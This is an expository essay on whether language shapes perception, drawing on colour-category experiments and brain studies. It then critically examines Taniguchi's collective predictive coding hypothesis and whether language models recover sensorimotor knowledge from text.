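Russian has no everyday word that covers all blues, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed people three blue squares, one above two others, and asked which of the lower two matched the top one. The squares stayed in view until the person answered. At the end of the session, each person sorted the 20 blues used in the test into two groups to locate their own boundary. Russian speakers sorted them into *goluboy* and *siniy*, and English speakers into "light blue" and "dark blue". On average, the two groups of speakers placed the boundary at almost the same shade.

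People did the matching task with no second task, while silently rehearsing a string of digits, and while remembering a spatial pattern. Rehearsing digits occupies the part of the mind that would otherwise supply words. The table gives the average response times of the 21 Russian speakers in the analysis when the two lower squares were similar shades.

| Other task | Both shades in one Russian category | One *goluboy*, one *siniy* |
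|---|---|---|
| None | 1,288 ms | 1,164 ms |
| Remembering a spatial pattern | 1,270 ms | 1,162 ms |
| Rehearsing digits | 1,260 ms | 1,325 ms |

Russian speakers told two shades of blue apart 124 milliseconds faster when the shades had different names in Russian. This advantage disappeared when they rehearsed digits during the task, and they didn't have it when the shades were easy to tell apart. The 21 English speakers had no advantage at their own boundary between light and dark blue in any condition, although they could all describe the colors in those terms.

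However, when the shades were similar and there was no second task, Russian speakers were less accurate across the boundary (87% correct) than within a category (93%). Winawer and colleagues report that a speed-accuracy tradeoff does not explain their main findings, but the lower accuracy still fits poorly with the claim that the boundary makes colors easier to tell apart.

Other researchers have not always replicated effects of this kind. Cibelli and colleagues suggest that the effects depend on uncertainty and become too small to detect when people can see a color clearly. In their experiment, English speakers saw a blue or green hue and recreated it on a color wheel, either with the original in view or from memory after a short delay. People's errors were larger after the delay and followed the pattern expected if typical green and typical blue both influenced the result. In both conditions,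 a model with both categories fit the data better than one with no categories. The improvement was greater from memory (average squared error fell from 0.00099 to 0.00042) than with the color in view (0.00011 to 0.00008).

Cibelli and colleagues also applied the model to older data from speakers of Berinmo in Papua New Guinea and Himba in Namibia. Each language has five basic color terms, compared with eleven in English. The Berinmo boundary between *wor* (roughly yellow, orange and brown) and *nol* (roughly green, blue and purple) runs through colors that English speakers all call green. People in these studies saw a color and then picked it out from a pair, and they did best when the pair crossed a boundary in their own language. A model with Berinmo categories fit the Berinmo speakers' choices better than a model with English categories, with an error of 0.0017 compared with 0.0080. The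 English model was better for English speakers, and a comparison of Himba with English gave the same pattern.

The model also explains why people find it easier to pick out the original color from two in the same category when the original is the more typical one. In the example with equal variances, suppose someone sees the shade at 1.2, calls it by the first name and remembers it as 0.6. Offered 1.2 and 1.8, the person correctly chooses 1.2 because it is closer to the remembered shade. But someone who sees 1.8 remembers it as 0.9 and wrongly chooses 1.2 from the same pair. An account in which categories merely blur the differences between their members would not predict this asymmetry.

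A researcher could explain away any failed replication by suggesting that people saw the color too clearly to be uncertain. A fair test therefore has to vary the uncertainty deliberately, as the delay did.

In a 2013 experiment, the psychologist Gary Lupyan and Emily Ward played people a word or noise, then showed a picture to one eye and flashing patterns to the other. The patterns often kept people from noticing the picture. People detected it more often after hearing the right word for it than after hearing noise, and less often after hearing the wrong word. In a 2025 review that includes such word-cueing studies, Slivac, Hagoort and Flecken conclude that language can reliably modify perceptual processes, but note that researchers still disagree about how.

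### Evidence from the brain

Brain recordings might show whether words affect an early stage of vision or only how people use what they see. For years, the main evidence for an early effect came from speakers of Greek, which has separate words for light and dark blue. Researchers recorded the visual mismatch response, an electrical signal that the brain produces when something changes unexpectedly, even if the person isn't paying attention. Greek speakers had a stronger response than English speakers to a change between light and dark blue, but the two groups responded alike to changes between shades of green.

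Rosario Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*. They built networks of simulated neurons with 12 regions connected like the parts of the human brain used for seeing, hearing, speaking and acting. The networks first learned two shades of blue and two of green. The two shades of each color activated partly overlapping sets of neurons. Half of the networks then learned one word for both blues, as in English, and the other half learned a word for each, as in Russian. All the networks learned one word for both greens.

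The two blues produced similar activity in the English version of the network, where a shared word increased their overlap, and distinct activity in the Russian version, where separate words helped keep them distinct. Learning a word could plausibly have a lasting effect in this way, by changing the connections that represent a color. But Tomasello and colleagues support their model partly by its similarity to the Greek recordings, and more recent work has cast doubt on the interpretation of those recordings.

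In several experiments, Martinovic, Delov and colleagues (June 2026) found that early electrical responses to color reflect its hue, saturation and brightness contrast, and how the visual system adapts to them, rather than its category. They conclude in *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* that the evidence for categorical perception of color before attention has been "significantly eroded". Their results count against an automatic early effect of color categories on perception, but a later effect remains possible.

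Brain scans of people looking at objects give better support for an influence of language, though they do not establish when it occurs. In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared brain activity with three vision networks that had the same structure but different training. One, CLIP, had learned to match pictures with captions, another had learned category labels, and the third had learned from pictures alone. The researchers measured whether objects that produced similar activity in the part of the brain that recognizes objects, on the underside toward the back, were also represented similarly in each network.

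In four sets of scans, from 94 people without brain damage, CLIP explained some brain activity that the other two networks did not. Its advantage was greater on the left side of the brain, where most people's language areas are, and about the same in deaf people who named the objects in sign language as in hearing people who named them aloud. However, CLIP was also trained on an unusually large collection of pictures, and captions describe relations between things that people could learn without language.

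Chen and colleagues therefore studied 33 people who had had strokes. These patients looked at gray pictures of 14 fruits and vegetables and judged whether each was usually red. Another scan measured the condition of the nerve fibers between the visual area and a language region called the left angular gyrus. The better the condition of these fibers, the more activity in the visual area resembled activity in CLIP (a correlation of 0.41) and the less it resembled activity in the network trained only on pictures (−0.50). The analysis controlled for total brain damage. The corresponding fibers on the right side showed no such relationship for either network.

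The comparison with the right side makes a general effect of brain damage unlikely. But the task required knowledge about objects that people normally know by name, so patients with intact connections may have been better able to name the pictures silently. The scans are also too slow to separate the first visual response from signals that language regions send to the same area a moment later. Chen and colleagues suggest either that language regions influence the visual area while a person is looking, or that the visual area changed in the months after the stroke. They describe the role of language as "neither necessary nor sufficient", because monkeys' visual areas are organized in much the same way.

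### Perception, memory or judgment

Critics accept that language affects performance in many of these experiments, but dispute that it affects what people see. Winawer and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that people in color-memory experiments remember a color both as an image and as a word. When asked which two of three similar chips belong together, they may choose the two with the same name because they have no better basis for choosing. In 2016, the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued more broadly that experiments said to show thought changing perception usually show a change in judgment, memory, attention or willingness to give a certain answer.

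The experiment on Russian blues was partly a reply to Pinker. The colors stayed in view, each question had a correct answer, and few people deliberately take a tenth of a second longer to respond, so memory and guesswork are poor explanations for the result. But language may have affected judgment rather than perception. Someone comparing two blues may silently name them, and different names are a quick extra clue that the colors differ. That person could answer faster even if the blues looked exactly as they do to an English speaker. The effect of rehearsing digits fits this explanation equally well.

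Measuring thresholds, the smallest differences people can detect, would be a more direct test. *Language and Color Perception* cites research in which Korean speakers showed a category effect for a color distinction that English lacks, although their thresholds were the same as English speakers'. Language apparently affected how the Korean speakers used the difference between the colors but not whether they could see it.

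Lupyan and Ward's results with hidden pictures are harder to explain as an effect on judgment, because people only had to detect that something was there. A general willingness to say yes after hearing a word would not explain why the wrong word made detection worse. But hearing a word may lead people to look for certain features, and Firestone and Scholl do not count such effects of attention as changes in perception itself. Those who think words change perception can reply that if attention changes what a person detects, the distinction between attention and perception is partly a matter of definition.

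The symbol emergence framework does not depend on the strongest claim in this dispute. The internal representation z is whatever state an agent uses to categorize and predict, and it need not be an early stage of vision or a conscious experience of color. If hearing "vinegar" makes someone expect a sour taste from a bottle that looks like wine, the sign has worked as a prior, even though the bottle looks the same. The evidence from memory supports this weaker claim well. The formula also predicts only slight effects when a color is clearly visible, so weak or absent effects in good light are not a serious problem for it.

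The framework needs more than this to explain how words permanently improve the way people encode what they sense, as they did in Ohmer's networks and in Taniguchi's agents that learned from raw images. The human evidence for a permanent change is weaker. *What the online manipulation of linguistic activity can tell us about language* contrasts long-term perceptual learning, caused by years of distinguishing colors in one language, with an influence that language has only while a person is looking. If years of speaking Russian had permanently changed people's vision, rehearsing a few digits should not have removed the advantage. But Ohmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who practiced new color categories became better at telling apart colors on either side of the new boundary, so training can have some lasting effect. A useful experiment would teach two groups to sort the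 same objects, give only one group names for them, and later test both groups on new objects while they rehearse digits. If the group that learned names still did better, the words would have changed something that no longer depended on having them in mind.

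## The hypothesis that language predicts a society's experience

If a word can act as a prior on what one person perceives, a shared vocabulary acts as a prior for everyone who uses it. Some vocabularies make better priors than others. For example, people with separate words for wine and vinegar will predict what they are about to taste more accurately than people with one word for both. In *Collective predictive coding hypothesis*, Taniguchi proposes that a society forms its language to predict the combined sensory experience of its members. He extends predictive coding, a theory about single brains, to a whole society.

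### Predictive coding and free energy in one brain

According to predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. In the standard model of the cortex, as Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa summarize it, higher levels predict the activity of lower levels, and the lower levels send up only the errors in those predictions. The brain uses these errors to revise its interpretation of what it senses and, over time, its model of the world. Under the neuroscientist Karl Friston's broader free-energy principle, perception, learning and action are all ways of reducing a single quantity, called free energy.

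This free energy measures information and has nothing to do with heat or fuel. Suppose an agent makes an observation o and forms a belief q(z) about its hidden cause. The free energy of that belief is

F = E_q[ −log p(o | z) ] + KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) )

The first term, the prediction error, is large when the causes the agent believes in would rarely produce what it observed. The second term, called regularization, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior.

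The example of the hissing tin shows how the two terms trade off. The prior for rice is 0.3, and the likelihoods are 0.9 for rice and 0.1 for pasta. The table gives the free energy of three possible beliefs, in bits.

| Belief after the hiss | Prediction error | Regularization | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still 30% rice | 2.37 | 0 | 2.37 |
| Certainly rice | 0.15 | 1.74 | 1.89 |
| 79% rice | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.56 |

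Free energy is lowest at a belief of 79%, the posterior given by Bayes' rule. It cannot fall below the surprisal of the hiss, which is 1.56 bits (−log₂ 0.34). An agent that cannot calculate the posterior exactly can therefore approximate it by looking for a belief with low free energy. It can also reduce free energy in the long run by improving its model, so that fewer things surprise it.

### From one brain to a society

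Taniguchi's argument has four premises:

1. Each person learns internal representations that predict that person's own sensory experience. Infants start doing this before they know any words.
2. Nobody can observe anyone else's internal representations, so people can coordinate them only by exchanging signs.
3. People accept or reject signs according to their own beliefs. Together, these decisions amount to decentralized Bayesian inference, in which the shared sign is the hidden variable.
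4. The language that results encodes information about the world as all its speakers have sensed it, and it takes the form that makes their experience most predictable.

One brain combines evidence from the eyes, ears and hands into a single interpretation. Taniguchi compares each person to one of these senses, and language to the internal model that combines them. A brain can store new information because its connections can change. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi and colleagues argue that a society can do the same because signs are arbitrary, which leaves a community free to change what any word stands for. Taniguchi (2025), in *Beyond Individuals*, goes further and views a group linked by language as a single entity that does predictive coding. *System 0/1/2/3* (2025) adds this group-level cognition, as "System 3", to the familiar division of thought into a fast System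 1 and a slow System 2. The hypothesis does not require treating the group as a mind, since a population can settle on useful words without being one.

Research on infants and robots supports the first premise, and few people would dispute the second. The third is much less secure. The theorem behind it covers only a listener's choice of word while categories stay fixed, and in experiments people accepted many names that fit badly.

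The fourth premise claims both that language encodes information about the world and that the need to predict experience gave language its form. The first claim is plainly true, since someone who has never been to Kyoto can learn from a guidebook which side of the city the river is on. The second does not follow from it. Tree rings, for example, record past rainfall in detail, but trees do not grow them for that purpose. The second claim distinguishes the hypothesis from common sense and Taniguchi's approach from language games that reward successful communication, because he holds that a sign system develops to help people predict the world as well as to communicate.

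Taniguchi also suggests that language developed grammar, with sentences built from parts, because a list of category names isn't enough to combine what many people have sensed. This is still speculation, since none of the simulated groups has developed a grammar.

### The group model and its three costs

The hypothesis describes a group of K people, all observing the same object, with one generative model:

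p(w, z_1, …, z_K, o_1, …, o_K) = p(w) ∏_k p(z_k | w) p(o_k | z_k)

To generate data, the model first draws a sign w. For each of K people, it then draws an internal representation typical of that sign and an observation typical of that representation. The two-agent naming game uses the same model with K = 2. In principle, w can also be a whole sentence.

People face the problem in reverse. Each person infers z_k from o_k privately, and together they have to infer w from everyone's z_k through some kind of language game.

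The collective free energy of the group has three parts:

F = Σ_k E[ −log p(o_k | z_k) ] + Σ_k E[ KL( q(z_k | o_k) ‖ p(z_k | w) ) ] + KL( q(w) ‖ p(w) )

The first sum adds up everyone's prediction errors. A person who mistakes vinegar for wine makes such an error on tasting it. The second sum, individual regularization, measures how untypical each person's perception of a thing is, given its name. Someone who hears "stone" but sees what looks to her like a sponge adds a lot to this sum. The last term, collective regularization, appears once for the whole group. It measures how far the choice of words for this object departs from how often the group uses those words in general.

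Suppose Ann and Ben are looking at an unlabeled bottle, and "wine" and "vinegar" are equally common words. Something called wine would give Ann her impression with probability 0.8, and something called vinegar would with probability 0.1. For Ben, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Their impressions are fixed, so the prediction error is the same whatever they call the bottle. The other two terms, measured in bits, depend on how often they would choose "wine".

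| Chance of "wine" | Individual regularization | Collective regularization | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.64 | 0 | 3.64 |
| 100% | 1.64 | 1.00 | 2.64 |
| 94% | 1.88 | 0.68 | 2.56 |

Bayes' rule again gives the best choice. The pooled evidence is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 for wine and 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 for vinegar, so the probability of wine is 0.32 / 0.34, or 94%.

The collective cost is zero when people choose words without regard to the object, as in the first row, so a low collective cost alone does not show that a language is good. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa measured both kinds of regularization for the agents that named scanned fruit and vegetables. Agents that played the naming game had a higher collective cost than agents that accepted every name (2.27 compared with 1.95), but a lower individual cost (21.54 compared with 22.84) and a lower total. With ten equally common signs,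 the collective cost can be at most about 2.30 in these units, so the naming agents' evidence nearly always pointed to one definite sign.

### From a common object to a common word

The group model already contains a shared sign that influences everyone's perception, which is awkward for a theory of where shared signs come from. In their November 2026 paper, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa try to derive the shared sign from the simpler case of two people looking at the same object.

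Suppose half the objects on a beach are pebbles and half are sticks, and half of each kind are wet. Ann and Ben each perceive an object's shape correctly 90% of the time and its wetness correctly 90% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. If they look at two different objects, the probability that both perceive a pebble is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If they look at the same object, it is 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.41. Neither has said anything, but their private states have become statistically dependent because the states have a common cause. In general,

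p(z_A, z_B) = ∫ P(ξ) r_A(z_A | ξ) r_B(z_B | ξ) dξ

where ξ is the object, P(ξ) is how common it is, and r_A and r_B are how often it produces each private state in Ann and in Ben.

The derivation then compares this probability with what it would be for two unrelated objects:

V = log [ p(z_A, z_B) / ( p(z_A) p(z_B) ) ]

When Ann and Ben both perceive a pebble, the ratio is 0.41 / 0.25 = 1.64 and V is 0.71 bits. When Ann perceives a pebble and Ben a stick, the ratio is 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36 and V is −1.47 bits. The free energy of the pair is the sum of their individual free energies minus the average value of V, so compatible private states lower it. This benefit arises because the two people are looking at the same thing, whereas many models of communication add a reward for agreement by hand. The calculation requires each person's expectations to match how often that person senses each thing,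 a condition that Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa call marginal calibration.

The next step assumes that the world consists of a limited number of kinds, such as pebbles and sticks. The joint distribution of Ann's and Ben's private states then splits into one part for each kind:

p(z_A, z_B) = Σ_w π_w p(z_A, z_B | w)

Here π_w is the proportion of objects of kind w. For two people this is exact. The index w takes only a few values, applies to both people and carries over from one object to the next, as a word must. Ann can tell Ben the index, although she cannot transmit her perception of the object.

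So far the model allows Ann's and Ben's perceptions of a pebble to be related in ways that the word "pebble" does not capture. To get the group model, one has to ignore this and treat the two perceptions as independent once the kind is known:

p(z_A, z_B | w) ≈ p(z_A | w) p(z_B | w)

The group model ignores the conditional mutual information I(z_A; z_B | w). On the beach, Ann's and Ben's perceptions of shape have 0.32 bits of information in common, and so do their perceptions of wetness. The words "pebble" and "stick" account for the shape but not the wetness, so the model leaves out half of the information their perceptions have in common. More words would capture some of it, but real objects differ in so many ways that some dependence will always remain.

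If everyone in a larger group looks at the same object, the derivation works much as it does for two people. But the main version for larger groups adds up overlapping pairs, weighting each by 1/(N − 1) in a group of N people. It is still an open problem whether this version reduces to a single shared word.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation explains why a common label would be useful to two people with different senses, which earlier versions took for granted, but not why they would start using one. Two security cameras pointed at the same street, for example, have related pictures but no language. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa therefore call the index a "candidate" for a shared word, which interaction and learning must turn into a real one.

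They also assume the shared object and the categories and, as in the naming game, leave out people's awareness of attending to the object together. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa describe the division into kinds as a modeling device, not a claim about what the world is made of, and they note that private observations do not determine a unique division. This is a serious gap in an account of words. On the beach, "wet" and "dry" would capture exactly as much of what Ann and Ben have in common as "pebble" and "stick" do. The choice between these vocabularies must depend on something besides the common object, probably what people want to do with the things they find.

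Finally, the model assumes that the agents cooperate. The speaker names the object honestly, the listener weighs the name fairly, and both follow the same procedure. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa say that acquiring this practice would amount to inventing a method of decentralized inference, and that they do not model how a population could do so. Similarly, Taniguchi acknowledges that the 2024 paper does not explain why humans developed symbolic communication when other species did not. The paper's account requires the abilities to form categories and to judge whether to believe others, and it gives no reason to think that only humans have them.

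### The state of the evidence

Taniguchi wrote in 2024 that there was not yet enough empirical evidence to support the hypothesis. He said the first experiment on how people accept names gave it some support, and he called for more experiments and simulations, including tests of how far a group can reduce its free energy.

The 2026 simulations provide a partial answer. In the four-cluster world, the score for how well the agents' private states fit the world was a free energy that the agents were not trained to reduce. Lower scores are better, and agents that played the naming game scored −0.60, compared with −0.07 for agents that never communicated and 0.12 for agents that accepted every name. This shows that exchanging names can reduce a group's free energy when simulated agents follow the right rule for accepting names. Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge in *Generative Emergent Communication*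 that whether human conversation does anything similar is an open question.

The hypothesis would benefit from independent scrutiny, because the papers that extend it to science, music, conscious experience and atoms all have Taniguchi as an author. Several of the main objections come from older debates about what language is for and whether theories of the predictive brain are testable.

### Other uses of language

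People use language to describe things, but also to persuade, deceive, organize work and impress each other. "Thank you" and "I promise" do not describe anyone's sensory experience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Predication and Syntax* (2026) hypothesizes that the first words served only to request things or call people over. In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi and colleagues concede that their framework does not fully cover pragmatics, or how people use language in context.

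Coordination is the easiest of these uses to reconcile with the hypothesis. Later versions of the group model include each person's actions, so a message can be a shared cause of two people's plans, as in the example of carrying a sofa. "Pass the salt" helps both people predict what will happen next, because it makes the listener likely to pass the salt.

Deception is harder to explain, but it also depends on prediction. A lie works only on listeners who let words change what they expect, and they would stop doing so if words were usually uninformative. This is a good argument that language has to carry information about the world, but a weaker one that predicting experience determined which words people have. Teenagers replace existing words with slang to show which group they belong to, and the slang need not help anyone predict anything better than the old words did.

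Collective free energy also adds up everyone's free energy as if the group were one person. A fishmonger who calls every fish "fresh" earns money by doing so but makes the word less informative for the whole town. If individuals can gain by making the group's predictions worse, the theory needs a separate explanation for why they usually don't. The hypothesis is more plausible as an account of how people who already cooperate come to describe their surroundings than of language as a whole.

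### A model that also fits atoms

In *Atom as an Agent* (October 2026), the physicist Koji Hashimoto and Taniguchi apply the same framework to magnets. They simulated a square grid of 1,024 atoms, each of which observes only its own spin, up or down. One atom proposes a number as the shared variable. Its four neighbors each accept or reject it according to how well it explains their own spins, and it replaces the old number only if all four accept. The atoms' associations between the shared number and their spins were random at first but almost identical across the grid after training. The average of the atoms' estimates of the shared number also closely followed the grid's magnetization.

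Hashimoto and Taniguchi say that their mathematics is standard latent-variable modeling, in which a hidden variable accounts for related observations. A shared variable describes atoms just as well, so it is hard to see what the equations explain about language in particular.

The framework has other applications. *On Parallelism in Music and Language* (2025) replaces signals from the outside world with emotional states inferred from inside the body. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (2024) applies the framework to the structure of conscious experience. *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (Taniguchi, Takagi and colleagues, 2024) treats experimental data as observations, scientists' private ideas as internal representations and published papers as signs. Peer review takes the place of the listener's decision, since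 reviewers judge a paper by how well it fits their own beliefs. Science may suit the hypothesis better than everyday talk, because scientists deliberately judge theories by what they predict. But the comparison with peer review remains an analogy until someone measures whether reviewers accept papers at the rates the model requires.

Taniguchi regards this generality as an advantage because it brings many separate studies under one principle. He also describes the 2024 model as conceptual. It becomes concrete only when researchers specify the probability distributions and how agents communicate. This defense is reasonable, and general mathematics is often useful. The bell curve, for example, describes both people's heights and measurement errors, but it doesn't explain why people grow. Similarly, the group model can explain language only through the specific assumptions that researchers add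 to it.

The magnet example also weakens one kind of evidence for the hypothesis. Hashimoto and Taniguchi note that their four-neighbor rule does not in general sample the correct pooled posterior. In a simple case where every atom has the same evidence, the rule counts the evidence of 5 atoms instead of all 1,024. The atoms still reached the right pattern, so a group can develop a useful shared sign without carrying out the inference that the hypothesis attributes to it.

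### Whether any result could refute it

Researchers have long debated whether predictive coding is testable even in one brain. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (2026) cites papers titled "Is predictive coding falsifiable?" and "Testable or bust". The theory is hard to test because almost any behavior reduces free energy under some choice of prior.

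Suppose Ann and Ben call their bottle "vinegar" nine times out of ten, although their evidence favors wine by 16 to 1. With an even prior, the theory predicts that they would nearly always say "wine". But someone can explain this afterward by proposing that their prior favored vinegar by 144 to 1. Dividing by 16 gives odds of 9 to 1 for vinegar, so their behavior now minimizes free energy. A prior can be chosen this way to fit any choice of words about any single object.

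Taniguchi's hypothesis is a claim about how human language forms, so some possible facts about language have to count against it. The free-energy principle can fairly be defended as a mathematical framework that scientists should judge by the models it leads to, but that defence does not extend to the hypothesis. To make the hypothesis testable, researchers would need to measure the prior and the likelihoods separately, before looking at which names people choose. The study of naming in pairs of people did part of this by estimating the fit of each name from how the listener had sorted the circles. That test could have failed, because acceptance might have turned out to be unrelated to fit.

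### Predictions that could fail

Taniguchi and colleagues predict in *Generative Emergent Communication* that a language developed by agents with similar bodies in some environment should be a good prior for anyone else who learns about that environment. Newcomers who learn the language should therefore build an accurate model of their surroundings sooner than newcomers who do not. A fair test would need a third group that learns the same words with their meanings shuffled, to rule out that any set of labels helps. If the real language worked no better than the shuffled one, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

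Another test could compare prediction with other reasons people adopt words. Several people with different partial views of some objects could develop names for them while one prestigious or well-paid member promotes a less informative vocabulary. The hypothesis implies that the group should tend to adopt the more predictive names, at least over many exchanges. If the group regularly adopted that member's names instead, prediction would be a minor influence on vocabulary.

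The formula for collective free energy also implies that larger groups observing the same things should develop finer vocabularies. It counts an individual term for each person who observes an object, but counts the collective term only once. Suppose a group replaces the word "fish" with two more precise, equally common words. This adds 1 bit to the collective term for each fish. If the more precise word reduces each person's individual term by 0.3 bits, two people save only 0.6 bits and should keep the single word, while four people save 1.2 bits and should adopt the two words. Experimenters could test this by varying group size while keeping the objects and the amount of practice the same.

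Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa suggest varying how reliably agents attend to the same object and how much their perceptions depend on each other within a category. Varying the second could test the model precisely in people. For the misleading shampoo bottle, the group model gives "drink" a probability of 0.9, when 0.75 would be correct. If pairs of people settled near 0.75, they would be reasoning better than the model, and its step that ignores differences within categories would be wrong as a description of how people combine what they know.

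## Whether language models inherit a society's model of the world

A language model can describe what happens to someone who drinks vinegar by mistake, although it has never tasted anything. Collective predictive coding holds that people have encoded their experience in language. If so, a model trained on enough text might decode some of that experience. Taniguchi and colleagues call this the collective world model hypothesis.

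### Two kinds of world model

Taniguchi and colleagues think people disagree about whether language models have a "world model" partly because the term has two meanings. A Type 1 world model is an agent's own predictive model, which it learns by sensing and acting. A toddler who knows how far a cup can tip before it spills has one. A Type 2 model is objective knowledge about things and their relations, such as the contents of an atlas.

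A language model cannot learn a Type 1 model because it has no body, and with no access to the world it has no obvious source for a Type 2 model. Still, some researchers have found representations of places and dates inside language models, though others have found that the models simulate even simple worlds unreliably.

The proposed solution is that the model's knowledge only looks objective. It comes from countless Type 1 models, which people have pooled in language. Society is the encoder, turning people's internal representations into text, and the language model is the decoder:

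{z_k} → m → z_LM

Here z_k is person k's internal representation, m is the text, and z_LM is the state the text produces inside the language model. Taniguchi and colleagues compare a body of text to a fossil record of a society's inferences about the world. They expect a language model to recover the relations between experiences, but not anyone's actual experience. Older word models already captured some of these relations. For example, subtracting the numbers representing "UK" from those for "London" and adding those for "France" gave roughly the numbers for "Paris".

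A language model can inherit a society's model of the world only if language encodes sensory structure, the statistics of words preserve that structure, and learning to predict the next word recovers it.

### What text can carry

People born blind provide good evidence that language carries some sensory structure. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many of them associate colors with adjectives much as sighted people do, such as red with "hot" and blue with "cold". A sighted person could learn to associate red with "hot" from seeing glowing embers, but a blind person probably learned it from what other people say.

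Some of this knowledge may come from inference, however. A study presented at the cognitive science conference CogSci (2025) tested whether people born blind infer how objects look from what they are for. Someone who knows that fairytale books have to appeal to children could guess that they are colorful without being told.

There is also a strict limit on what a model can learn from text alone. If Z is people's experience and M is the text, then

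I(Z; Z_LM) ≤ I(Z; M)

The model's state cannot contain more information about the experience than the text does. Suppose a baker can distinguish eight equally common stages of dough by feel, so that specifying the stage takes 3 bits. If the baker writes only "sticky" or "smooth", each covering four stages, the word conveys 1 bit, and training on it cannot recover the other 2. A longer description would convey more, but only about differences that somebody puts into words.

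Word statistics preserve much of what people do write down. Suppose "lemon" appears near "sour" 8 times and near "peel" 6 times, while for "lime" the counts are 6 and 8. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two words have the same pattern of neighbors, is then

(8 × 6 + 6 × 8) / (10 × 10) = 0.96

A program can therefore learn that lemons and limes are alike without tasting either. But the statistics also reflect what people find worth writing. Writers rarely mention obvious facts, such as that a floor is solid, and advertisers choose words that sell products. Taniguchi and colleagues treat each sentence as a sample from a society's collective inference about its experience. This is a considerable idealization, because text includes novels, advertisements and lies.

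### What next-word prediction recovers

In *Beyond Individuals*, Taniguchi argues that next-word prediction is the most effective way to learn language, because language already represents the structure of what everyone has observed. This argument depends on the two earlier steps. The model learns the probability of the text, so it learns about the observations only as far as the text reflects them.

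Taniguchi and colleagues also say that a model that predicts text well must have an internal structure that mirrors people's. This claim is too strong, because an enormous lookup table could give the right probability for every next word without representing lemons and limes as similar. Real networks are far too small to store such a table, which favors representing similar things similarly, but only experiments can show how closely their representations resemble human concepts.

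Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models with people on about 4,442 words. The people and models had rated each word on general features such as emotional arousal, on how much people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, and on how much they use each of five body parts to interact with it. The researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table counts the features for which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

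| Model | Training data | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body parts (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The models that learned only from text matched people on some general features but on none of the senses or body parts. Xu and colleagues suggest that movement is especially hard to learn from text because people seldom describe it.

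Images seem to help, since GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on features closely related to vision. How closely a feature relates to vision explained 70% of the variation in improvement between those two models, but only 26% for Gemini and PaLM. However, GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its use of images, and companies disclose little about how they train their models. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 closely matches people's associations between concepts and 71 colors. The role of images is unclear here too, because GPT-4 could have learned these associations from pictures.

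Low scores may also reflect how researchers ask the question. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, gave GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings of 2,358 English words. They measured how closely the model and people agreed on which words have similar sensory and motor features. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings instead raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also improved agreement about movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

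The model probably had much of this information already, since a few thousand ratings are unlikely to have taught it all. Yet before the extra training, its ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, even though GPT-4o-mini can process pictures. Poor ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The format of the extra training also mattered, since training on questions and answers barely improved the ratings.

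Newer models also match people better when they rate words on given features than when they produce their own associations. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. When the models rated nouns on 14 features such as taste, emotion and movement, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, compared with a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. In an open-ended test, the models listed associations for abstract words such as "justice", which the researchers sorted into sensory or motor properties, inner states, social properties and verbal associations. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, compared with a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models did no better. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did.

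The hypothesis concerns a model's internal structure more than the lists it generates, so the ratings are the more relevant test. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside two Gemma models whose activity correlated with most of the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Models trained only to predict text produced somewhat more humanlike lists than models further trained as assistants, so next-word prediction does not explain the whole gap. However, many of the leading models also learn from pictures, so their success does not come from text alone.

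### Comparing language models with vision models

Another test compares a language model directly with a vision model that learned from pictures without captions. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on the same representation of reality as they improve, whatever kind of data they learn from. Taniguchi and colleagues expect some convergence because the people who produced the text were observing the same world.

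The usual measure starts with a picture and its caption. The vision model finds the ten most similar pictures in a collection, and the language model finds the ten most similar captions. If three of those captions belong to pictures the vision model found, the score is 0.3.

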